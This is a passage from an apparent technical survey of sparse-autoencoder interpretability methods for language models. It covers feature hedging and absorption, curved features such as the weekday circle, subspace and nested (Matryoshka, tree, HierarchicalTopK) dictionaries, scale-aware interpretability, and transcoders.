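To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it, and compared it with the original SAE trained further on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose some of what the new latents now represent. In one L1 SAE, after a latent for CSS stylesheets was added, an older latent for an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets lost part of the new latent's direction. Hedging on Gemma 2 2B was most severe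 in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536, the largest size tested.

Hedging also weakens one of the controls in *HiPACE*. Zhang and colleagues ruled out hedging because the encoder and decoder vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But hedging changes both vectors alike, so one would expect a high similarity whether or not it occurred.

### What better training could fix

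L0 and dictionary width are training choices, but correcting a poor choice of either can make another problem worse. A wider dictionary reduces hedging but leaves more room for absorption and compounds. A higher L0 removes some of the incentive to combine features, which may be why Peng and colleagues' parent latents returned, but raising it too far produces other mixtures. The suitable L0 also depends on the dictionary's size. In the 50-feature simulation, the suitable L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6 when the dictionary had only 25 latents.

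Absorption is harder to remove by tuning because it improves the score of an SAE trained only for accuracy and sparsity. When a child latent can supply the parent's direction, keeping the parent latent active too makes the SAE less sparse without making it more accurate. Changing the objective can help. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, require small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, though Chanin and colleagues found that this increases hedging.

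Some ambiguity would remain under any objective that uses only activations. In a strict hierarchy, where a child feature is active only when its parent is, activations don't determine the child's direction. Interventions can add evidence, as they did for "short". They may also show that later layers never use the parts of some latent separately. Such a latent would be atomic for the model even if a person could easily divide the concept it represents.

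## Features that are subspaces or curves instead of single directions

The tests described so far treat a feature as one direction, but some concepts may not have one. The days of the week form a loop, with Sunday next to Monday, and a model could place them at equal steps around a circle, with day j at

(cos θ, sin θ), where θ = 360° × j / 7.

A circle needs two dimensions, and neither coordinate is a feature by itself because the two don't vary independently. On a unit circle, if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0. If a model stores days as points on a circle, the natural unit is the plane containing the circle, and no single direction in that plane should be called atomic.

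### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for features that are subspaces or curves in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They trained an SAE on the residual stream, grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the shapes the points formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also used their circles to add days or months. When the researchers moved an activation along the circle, the model's answer changed predictably.

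Goodfire, an interpretability company, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. When the model answered Monday, it gave Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday, so its output distributions also formed a rough circle.

However, a circle can arise without any circular variable. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder on lists of which words occur in a passage. Each of the 10,000 words was either present or absent, so every feature was one-dimensional by construction. The directions for the twelve months still formed a circle in calendar order.

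The months formed a circle because their occurrences are correlated. Neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages, and principal component analysis of the raw word lists already gives a circle. If two words often occur together, overlap between their directions can help reconstruction, because each word is evidence for the other. Overlap also allows smaller weights. Giving 10,000 words separate directions of length 1 requires a total squared weight of about 10,000, whereas projecting them onto 1,000 shared dimensions requires only 1,000. In a simpler test with 12 cyclically correlated features, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions it used pairs of opposite directions, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

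A circular plot is therefore weak evidence of a two-dimensional feature. The interventions are better evidence because they show that later layers use the position on the circle, regardless of what produced the circle. Prieto and colleagues don't attribute all such structure to correlation, and they distinguish features that encode whether something is present from features that encode a value.

### Activations as sums of points on curves

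In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues extend the linear representation hypothesis to curved features. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a line, a circle or the surface of a sphere. In their model, an activation is a sum of points, one from each active manifold:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over a small set of active manifolds.

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, and fᵢ maps that position to a point in activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this reduces to the usual sum of directions. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is easy to confuse with its embedding dimension. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle specifies a position on it, but an embedding dimension of 2, because it spans a plane.

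Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that networks satisfy this model, but they find suggestive shapes at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including a circle for days, a helix for years, lines for age and temperature, and a curved bowl for colours.

To test whether these shapes affect the model's output, they steered the model along them. For temperature, they divided prompts into bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and marked evenly spaced points between neighbouring averages. They then shifted the activation of a mid-range prompt to each point and recorded the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. Position along the path therefore affects the output, but the model may not represent temperature as one continuous quantity, since moving between the directions of two ordinary features, "cold" and "chilly", could also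 shift probability smoothly from one word to the other.

### When an SAE captures a manifold

An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. Formally, there must be a group S with no more latents than the embedding dimension, such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold,

where the sum runs over the latents in S.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions:

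1. The dictionary contains k directions that span exactly the manifold's k-dimensional subspace.
2. The coherence μ, which is the highest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary, is below 1/(2k − 1).
3. The reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ.

The fixed group then reconstructs the manifold with an error proportional to λ. Low coherence prevents directions outside the group from substituting for those in it. The limit on coherence is 1/3 for a circle, 1/5 for a sphere and 1/7 for a torus that spans four dimensions.

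These conditions are hard to meet. The theorem assumes that training has found the right directions, and its proof uses orthogonal matching pursuit rather than a trained encoder to choose the code. Coherence also depends on the whole dictionary, so two similar latents for an unrelated concept can violate the condition. In a published SAE for Mistral 7B, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found clusters of latents linked by cosine similarities of at least 0.5, which exceeds the theorem's limit even for a circle.

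Another difficulty is that ordinary latents can't be negative. On the circle above, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Two latents along the axes can't represent Wednesday, because one of them would have to equal −0.22. A circle centred on the origin needs at least three nonnegative latents. Two would be enough if the centre were at (2, 2), because their values would be 2 + cos θ and 2 + sin θ, which are always positive.

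### Capture, shattering and dilution

When an SAE uses more latents to represent a manifold than the manifold's embedding dimension, different latents can cover different parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish two forms. In shattering, each latent covers its own region with little overlap. In dilution, several redundant latents fire at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the curve. The table shows all three arrangements for the weekday circle, with illustrative numbers.

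| | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents for the circle | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| Active on one day | the same 2 | 1 | 5, partly shared with nearby days |
| Meaning of one latent | a coordinate, not a day | one day | a vague part of the week |
| Relation between latents | fire together | exclude one another | mixed |

Shattering produces latents that are easy to describe, but it is a poor way to represent continuous quantities. With seven evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, a point midway between two days has an error of length sin(180°/7), or 0.43. Fourteen directions reduce this to 0.22. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a feature fills part of a d-dimensional subspace and at most k latents may be active for it, with k < d, the number of directions must grow at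 least in proportion to

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k),

where ε is the permitted error relative to the feature's size. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the error multiplies this minimum by 32. With six active latents, six directions are enough for an exact reconstruction.

An L1 penalty favors extra directions even when enough latents can fire. For example, suppose a point of length 1 lies halfway between two perpendicular latents, and the loss is half the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of latent values. Adding a third latent that points straight at the point lowers the best loss from 0.131 to 0.095. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the subspace lowers the average loss, provided the penalty is small enough and the feature is spread evenly over a sphere, but their proof doesn't cover TopK.

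### The experiments on manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each activation was a 128-dimensional sum of points from four of the manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and k from 3 to 25. To measure how well an SAE captured each manifold, they kept only the few latents whose decoder directions best explained it and calculated how much of its variance those latents explained.

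Capture was best when k, the number of active latents, was about 4. With smaller k, unrelated manifolds shared latents and each manifold was split among them. With larger k, many redundant latents fired at each point. The peak is surprisingly low, because the eight shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so capturing four manifolds at once should take about 10 or 11 active latents. Capture at a k of 4 must therefore have been partial. In the same sweep, the statistical links between latents of one manifold were clearest at a k of about 8 to 16, which is closer to the expected number.

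Bhalla and colleagues examined five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. No design captured the manifolds compactly. The variance explained kept rising as they allowed more latents per manifold, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. Individual latents responded to limited, overlapping stretches of each curve. They conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute manifolds.

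Some of the latents for calendar years fired on years with the same final digit, and others followed the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat these latents as fragments of a helix, but "ends in 7" and "the 1980s" could also be ordinary features that the model adds together. To find out, researchers would have to change one of these features and check whether later layers use it separately.

### Recovering the groups

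If latents share a manifold, researchers need to find out which ones belong together. Similar decoder directions are an unreliable guide, because the two latents that capture a circle may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of firing. They write sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

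p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The first sum is over pairs of latents. Each h accounts for how often a latent fires, and each J measures the direct link between two latents after taking the others into account. If latents A and C fire together only because both depend on B, their correlation is positive but the J between them is 0. A standard clustering algorithm then groups latents with strong links of either sign. Mostly positive links within a group suggest capture, mostly negative links suggest shattering, and a mixture suggests dilution.

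Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising links separated the groups cleanly, while cosine similarity between decoder directions did not. But the probability that one latent fires given that another does worked about as well as the Ising links, so this small test doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra effort. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of measurement error in scientific text. The researchers still regard such grouping as a workaround, because dilution blurs the links it depends on.

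### Whether tiling explains disagreement between seeds

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries trained with different random seeds may disagree because a manifold can be tiled in many equally valid ways.

1. Many of the concepts that SAEs represent lie on manifolds. The evidence covers about ten hand-picked concepts, and nobody knows what share of latents belongs to such concepts.
2. SAEs tile these manifolds instead of capturing them. The Llama results support this.
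3. Different tilings have the same loss. This is true of a circle with points spread evenly around it, where rotating every latent by the same angle changes nothing. It fails for weekdays if activations cluster at seven points, because latents aimed at those points then do better than latents aimed between them.
4. Equally good tilings look different under the usual matching test. For fine tilings of a circle, they don't. If two runs each place seven evenly spaced latents around it, every latent has a counterpart within 25.7 degrees, which is a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Even four latents per run would pass the usual threshold of 0.7.

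Rotation can therefore make the matching test fail only when the tiles are coarse or a few latents jointly span a subspace. With three latents 120 degrees apart, for example, the similarity can fall to 0.5. One-to-one matching would also leave some latents unmatched if two runs used different numbers of tiles. The explanation may hold for such cases, but fine tiling of curves would make dictionaries look more stable.

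Their own comparison varied the SAE design, not the seed. Decoder directions aligned weakly between designs, but latent values aligned strongly on points from a single manifold. But any two SAEs that reconstruct those points well must preserve their arrangement, so latent values would probably align strongly whatever caused the individual latents to differ.

The rival explanation is that training gets stuck in solutions of unequal quality. Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by replacing one run's latents for a known manifold with another run's, briefly retraining the encoder, and comparing the loss. If both tilings are equally valid, the loss should stay the same, and longer training should not make the runs' latents more similar. If training got stuck, one set of latents should give a lower loss, and runs that start from that set should keep it. The artificial manifolds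 would be a good first test because their correct subspaces are known.

The evidence is mixed. Some of Gerasimov and colleagues' latents stayed unstable no matter how long training lasted, so short training doesn't fully explain the instability. But many of these unstable latents fired on letter sequences, which don't form an obvious curve.

### Learning subspaces from the start

The SAE that Dalili and Mahdavi propose, called SASA, makes a group of latents the basic unit. Each group k has an encoder matrix Eₖ and a decoder matrix Dₖ, and its code is the vector Eₖh. SASA keeps the s groups with the longest codes and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises

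‖h − Σ DₖEₖh‖² + λ Σ ‖DₖEₖ‖_*.

The first sum is over active groups and the second is over all groups. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and penalising it discourages the use of unnecessary dimensions within a group. Codes can be negative, so one two-dimensional group can represent the whole weekday circle.

They prove that for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, the best solution uses one group that spans exactly that subspace, provided the group is large enough and the penalty is small enough. The theorem doesn't cover several features at once, where the encoder also has to select the right groups.

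One experiment compared SASA with three ordinary designs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Every model had 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active values per token. In SASA, these active values came in 20 groups of six.

| Design | Loss recovered | First-letter absorption | Concept-family absorption | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
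| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

SASA had the least absorption, but it damaged the model's predictions three to four times as much as the other methods, leaving 1.3% of the loss unrecovered instead of 0.3 to 0.4%. The test on concept families, such as weekdays and countries, also favours SASA because it counts a group of six directions as one unit. The first-letter test is fairer because it scores each coordinate separately, but SASA's advantage on that test depends on sparsity. With 60 active values, BatchTopK had slightly less absorption than SASA (9.1% against 10.7%).

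A fairer test of grouping let each design use at most six directions to identify which member of a family a text mentioned. SASA was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary SAE. In Mistral 7B, removing the subspace of a month group cut the probability of naming a month from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing other groups barely changed it. This shows that the subspace affects whether the model names a month, but the experiment didn't test whether position within the subspace determines which month it names.

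Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, change the latent itself. Each latent computes a weighted sum of squared projections,

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx = Σ λⱼ(vⱼ · x)²,

where vⱼ and λⱼ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the matrix Wᵢ. With two perpendicular directions and both weights equal to 1, the latent's value on the weekday circle is cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. A single latent therefore responds equally to every day, and the two projections still show which day it is. One drawback is that x and −x always give the same value.

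The autoencoder reconstructs the matrix of products xxᵀ instead of x. Its loss is

‖X̂ − xxᵀ‖² / ‖xxᵀ‖² + α × density,

where X̂ = Σ zᵢWᵢ. The density term is lowest when each latent's activity is concentrated on a few inputs. Dooms and colleagues tried three versions on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. "Atomic" latents had one squared projection each, "composite" latents mixed a few, and "quadratic" latents had no such limit. Reconstruction improved in that order at every layer tested, as one would expect when each version allows more than the last. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, whereas the unrestricted ones usually spread over many more. Low-dimensional units thus appeared only when the design required them. Dooms and colleagues leave interventions on these latents to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the model uses them as units.

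### Whether a subspace is more nearly unique

The weekday points determine their plane, but any two independent directions in the plane describe them equally well. Similarly, the individual coordinates of a SASA group have no fixed meaning, because replacing Eₖ with REₖ and Dₖ with DₖRᵀ for any rotation R leaves the group's length, reconstruction and penalty unchanged. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that they often had to interpret groups by hand. The distances between days don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so they are better for comparing two runs.

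Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50%, but the space spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. This seems to favour subspaces, but it doesn't show that the autoencoders represent weekdays in the same small subspace. The comparison is between whole dictionaries, and two autoencoders that preserve most of the same information must span similar spaces.

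Dividing the activation space into subspaces also raises the atomicity problem again. One SASA group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six dimensions. The group could contain one feature for time or four smaller ones that happened to fit together, and a different group size might have separated them. A stronger test of uniqueness would match individual groups across seeds and group sizes and compare the planes or distances inside each matched pair.

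## Decompositions with coarse and fine levels

The SASA group for days, months, seasons and years may contain one feature or several, depending on the level of detail. If so, no single dictionary would be canonical, but each level could still have a canonical dictionary.

Researchers can choose how coarsely to describe a network's computation, but not every description at that level lets them follow it. Suppose a network adds whole numbers. "Odd or even" and "below 50 or not" are equally coarse descriptions of a number, but only the first is enough to follow the addition. Whether two numbers are odd or even determines whether their sum is odd or even. Knowing that two numbers are both below 50 doesn't determine whether their sum is below 50, because 10 + 20 is and 30 + 40 isn't.

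*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal version of this test. A level is self-contained if its variables predict their own behaviour as well without all the finer detail as with it. Leask and colleagues' advice to try several dictionary sizes for each task would make sense even if no level passed this test.

### Nested dictionaries

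Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put several levels inside one dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, keeps its latents in a fixed order, and the first few must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. With prefixes of 2, 4 and 8 latents, the loss is

L = ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + ‖h − ĥ₄‖² + ‖h − ĥ₈‖² + αL_aux,

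where ĥₘ = z₁d₁ + ... + zₘdₘ + c.

The encoder computes a single code z, and all three reconstructions use it. Latents 1 and 2 affect all three errors, latents 3 and 4 affect two, and latents 5 to 8 affect only the last.

An example with two families of features shows why the early latents become general. Each family has one parent and three children, and all eight features are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Every activation is the sum of one parent and one of its children, and the six combinations are equally common. The table compares three dictionaries that reconstruct these activations without error when all their latents are available.

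| Dictionary, in order | Error with 2 latents | With 4 | With 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six parent-and-child compounds, two latents unused | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Two parents, then six children | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Two family averages, then six corrections | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0 | 1.11 |

An ordinary SAE's loss measures reconstruction error only with all eight latents in use. That error is zero for all three, so the loss favours the compounds because they are the sparsest. The extra terms in the Matryoshka loss favour a general latent for each family, because a latent that fires on only one combination leaves most activations with no reconstruction at the first level.

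However, the best of the three dictionaries doesn't contain the true parents. Each of its first two latents points along a parent direction plus a third of each of that parent's child directions, so its cosine similarity with the parent is 0.87. This is feature hedging, a known side effect of Matryoshka training. Training favors hedging less when parents often occur without their children.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial tree of features. An ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered directions close to the true ones. They also adjusted the Matryoshka SAE's sparsity towards the true average number of active features, and they list this adjustment only for that SAE, so nesting may not account for the whole improvement.

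Their main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The results at an L0 of 40 were as follows.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka dictionaries explained about two percentage points less variance than ordinary ones and took roughly 50% longer to train. At higher L0, splicing in their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions about as much as splicing in ordinary ones. The Matryoshka latents also seemed less composite. In a separate pair of dictionaries, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder directions, compared with 55% in the BatchTopK ones.

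Matryoshka SAEs don't always reduce absorption. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2, the Matryoshka SAE had more first-letter absorption than the TopK SAE. Nesting also didn't clearly help on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers know which features of the board to look for. On the chess model, the Matryoshka SAE did somewhat worse than other designs at high L0.

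Researchers choose both the strength of the hierarchy and the number of levels. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each prefix by the number of latents it added, the model's loss after splicing improved to about that of BatchTopK, but absorption got worse. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect. Ten prefixes slightly reduced absorption but worsened both the model's loss and the latents' interpretability scores. They chose five as a reasonable compromise, not because the activations seemed to have five levels.

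### Trees of latents

A Matryoshka SAE has levels but doesn't record which specific latents belong under which general one. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, make these links part of training. Their hierarchical SAE consists of four complete dictionaries with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each latent in a larger dictionary can have one parent in the next smaller one. Training adds a penalty for each parent,

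0.01 × ‖f_parent − Σ f_child‖²,

where f is a latent's contribution to the reconstruction (its value times its direction) and the sum is over the parent's children. Training also occasionally replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's, so that the two become interchangeable. Every 5,000 steps, each latent is free to change parents and moves to the one with the most similar encoder vector. The 20% with the weakest similarity have no parent.

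In this design, children replace their parent, whereas in a Matryoshka SAE they add to it. If a text about a cat has the activation pet + cat, a Matryoshka SAE can use an early latent for "pet" and a later one for "cat". In the tree design, each dictionary must reconstruct the whole activation, and the children's contributions should add up to the parent's. A child that fires alone under its parent is therefore likely to be a compound of "pet" and "cat". The reconstruction condition in *Tree SAE* instead requires parent and child to form the child's concept together.

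On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a general parent latent was active 77% of the time when its more specific child was, compared with 66% for trees that Luo and colleagues assembled from separately trained SAEs. At 16,384 latents, absorption fell from about 16% to 8%, with almost no change in explained variance. On Qwen3 4B, however, the parent was active only 35% of the time when its child was, compared with 31% for the assembled trees. Training rewards agreement between parents and children, so better agreement is weak evidence that the model itself has the same tree.

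Forcing every latent to have a parent made parents and children agree less well, so some features may not belong in a tree at all. Others may need several parents. A latent for "Lily" could belong under both female names and flowers, but a tree allows it only one parent. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes a graph in which a latent can have several parents. The method compares whole sets of candidate parents to separate those that are jointly necessary from those that are redundant.

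### One dictionary for several sparsity budgets

A level can also be a number of active latents. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, introduce HierarchicalTopK, which minimises

L = (1/K) Σ ‖h − ĥ₍ⱼ₎‖², summed over j = 1, ..., K.

Here ĥ₍ⱼ₎ uses only the j latents with the largest values on that token. After training, the researcher can choose any number of active latents up to K. On Gemma 2 2B, one such SAE with K = 128 reconstructed activations at least as well as SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 active latents. Its interpretability score was almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, whereas ordinary SAEs scored lower with 128. Each training step took about 1% longer than an equally optimised TopK step.

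HierarchicalTopK has no permanently coarse latents, because the order of the latents changes from token to token. Its smallest budgets may favour narrow latents. If only one latent can represent a blue square, a "blue square" latent reconstructs it exactly, while a "blue" latent misses half of its squared length. Balagansky and colleagues found that their latents generally fired less often than those of ordinary SAEs, which is consistent with this, but they report no absorption scores. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which also trains on several budgets at once, argues instead that small budgets capture coarse concepts and larger ones add detail.

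| Method | What a level is | What a finer level does |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | a dictionary size | adds latents to the coarser ones |
| Tree in *From Atoms to Trees* | a dictionary size, with assigned parents | replaces each parent with its children |
| HierarchicalTopK | a number of active latents | adds the next strongest latents on that token |

These levels can differ. A rare, specific latent can have the strongest activation on a token, which puts it in the coarsest level of HierarchicalTopK, even though it would come late in a Matryoshka dictionary.

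### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues propose to look for levels using renormalisation, a family of methods that physicists use to relate descriptions of the same system at different scales. For example, physicists can coarse-grain a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, by dividing it into blocks of nine and replacing each block with a single magnet that points the way most of the nine do. They then adjust the interaction strengths so that the smaller grid still predicts large-scale quantities, such as the total magnetisation, and repeat the process.

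A detail is relevant if its influence grows under repeated coarse-graining and irrelevant if it shrinks, regardless of how large the influence is at the start. An influence of 0.01 that doubles at each step reaches 0.32 after five steps, while an influence of 0.5 that halves at each step falls to 0.016. Relevance also depends on what one wants to predict and at what scale. A feature for the exact wording of a sentence might matter for predicting the next token but not for predicting whether the model refuses a request.

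Greenspan and colleagues distinguish implicit scales, which arise in the network through training and use, from explicit scales, which come from the tool. Implicit scales in a language model include the few words over which it tracks grammar and the long stretches of text over which it tracks topic. Explicit scales include dictionary size, L0 and the number of principal components kept. A good tool should stop at the finest detail the network has learned, or at some coarser level the network's structure supports. They don't regard an SAE's size as a natural scale of the network, and they expect that a single natural scale, if one exists, would combine several measures.

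The property they most want is separation of scales, meaning that fine details can vary without materially changing coarse behaviour. If c stands for the coarse variables, f and f′ for any two permitted settings of the discarded details, and X for the behaviour of interest, the guarantee would be

|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε.

This guarantee is much stricter than requiring a good average score. Suppose a discarded latent changes X by 10 on one input in a million. Its average effect is 0.00001, which a splicing test would hardly detect, but the change on that one input violates the guarantee for any ε below 10. A rare dangerous behaviour could depend on such a latent. Greenspan and colleagues consider a probabilistic version of the bound more attainable, and expect rigorous versions to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

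So far this is a research agenda that leaves to future work a toy model of how features combine across scales and a general tool for real networks. Researchers have tested some of its parts separately. One method finds coarse variables in physical systems by looking for local summaries that carry information about distant regions. Another prunes a toy autoencoder by removing the parameters that the data barely constrain. Neither method provides a worst-case guarantee for a language model.

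### Whether imposed levels match the model's

Greenspan and colleagues argue that coarse-to-fine structure is probably intrinsic to learned representations, because Matryoshka SAEs and the matching pursuit SAEs of *From Flat to Hierarchical* both find it. But both methods favour finding coarse structure first. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct activations from its first few latents alone, and matching pursuit always picks the direction that explains the most of what remains. In the example with two families, general latents come first because the activations in each family share a component, whether or not the network uses that component separately.

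In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence from six SAE designs trained on the image representations of three models. For most designs, they linked latents into a parent-child graph based on how often one latent fires when another does. They then checked whether children were more specific than their parents, siblings were similar, and parents and children fired together with related strengths.

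An ordinary TopK SAE trained on the model CLIP did well on specificity and sibling similarity, although its training imposes no levels. About a third of its latents appeared in the graph. The matching pursuit SAE produced no graph on CLIP, because similar latents rarely fired together. The latents of the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes fired more consistently than those of the TopK SAE, but children were more specific than their parents only about as often as chance would predict. The version with nested sparsity budgets was the only one with substantially more than two levels.

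The clearest mismatch came from H-SAE, the design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), which builds the tree into the autoencoder. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a related design in which a child can contribute only if its parent is active. H-SAE's structure ensured that parents and children fired together consistently, but the children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. A training objective can therefore produce a tree whose parents and children fire together consistently, even though the tree has little to do with the concepts in the data.

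Even when parent and child latents were both active, the parent was often weaker when the child was stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, and it persisted in the Matryoshka designs. Their tests are limited because they cover only images and judge how specific a latent is by the similarity of the images that activate it. The tests also don't show whether the model uses a hierarchy, only whether the hierarchy makes sense.

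An intervention could test that. Bussmann and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs with prefix lengths drawn at random for each batch, and these performed about as well as the ones with fixed prefixes. The random-prefix SAEs suit this test better because their training doesn't single out a few fixed boundaries between coarse and fine levels.

1. Choose a boundary m and find two texts on which the first m latents have nearly the same values but the later ones differ. For example, one story might mention Lily and the other Sue.
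2. Exchange the later latents' contributions, leaving the first m and the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged.
3. Run the rest of the model. If the first m latents are a self-contained level that includes "female name", the model should still prefer "she" to "he", although it may now repeat the wrong name.
4. Repeat this for many boundaries, several random seeds, and random divisions of the dictionary that account for the same amount of variance.

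If the model has distinct levels, the coarse behaviour should become stable at particular boundaries, and the corresponding groups of latents should recur across seeds. If nested prefixes did no better than random divisions, their order would reflect the training objective more than the model's computation. If they did better than random divisions but stability improved smoothly with m, the model would have coarse and fine structure but no natural place to divide it, much as physicists can often vary the scale of a description continuously.

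## Decomposing the computation instead of the activations

The dictionaries in the previous sections, whether flat, curved or nested, describe the vectors that a network produces. Even a perfect description of those vectors may not show how the network computes them. Suppose one network computes the absolute value of x by adding two neurons, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), while another looks up the answer in a stored table. If their outputs are identical, an SAE trained on those outputs will learn the same dictionary for both.

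Olah argues that this matters little as long as researchers use SAEs only to describe what activations contain. An awkward dictionary may make the computation hard to follow, but it won't misrepresent it. Researchers risk misrepresenting the computation when they replace one of the model's layers with a sparse network, because the replacement may return the right outputs by a different method and then fail on inputs unlike its training data.

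### Transcoders

To trace a computation, researchers need to know how the latents before an MLP affect the latents after it. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, explain why this is difficult with SAEs. A latent usually spreads over many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by standing in for the whole MLP. If x is the MLP's input and y its output, the transcoder computes

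z = σ(Wx + b)
ŷ = Dz + c,

and training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty. An SAE has the same form but reconstructs its own input.

Connections between latents in different layers are then simple to calculate. Suppose latent A has the value 2 and decoder direction d, latent B in a later layer has encoder vector e, and d · e = 0.3. Ignoring normalisation, A adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to B's pre-activation through the residual stream. The weight 0.3 is the same for every input, and only A's value changes. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this separation to trace circuits, including the "greater-than circuit" in GPT-2 Small. Its transcoders, trained on three language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, were at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

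Several layers often strengthen the same feature in turn, which fills a circuit with near-duplicate latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore use a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction at layer l is

ŷ(l) = D(1→l)z(1) + D(2→l)z(2) + ... + D(l→l)z(l),

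where z(i) holds the latents that read at layer i, and D(i→l) holds the directions they write at layer l. For a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version replaced it with latents in the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another over several layers, and the cross-layer version hid this. If the model itself works that way, the shorter circuit is less faithful.

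### Replacement models and their error terms

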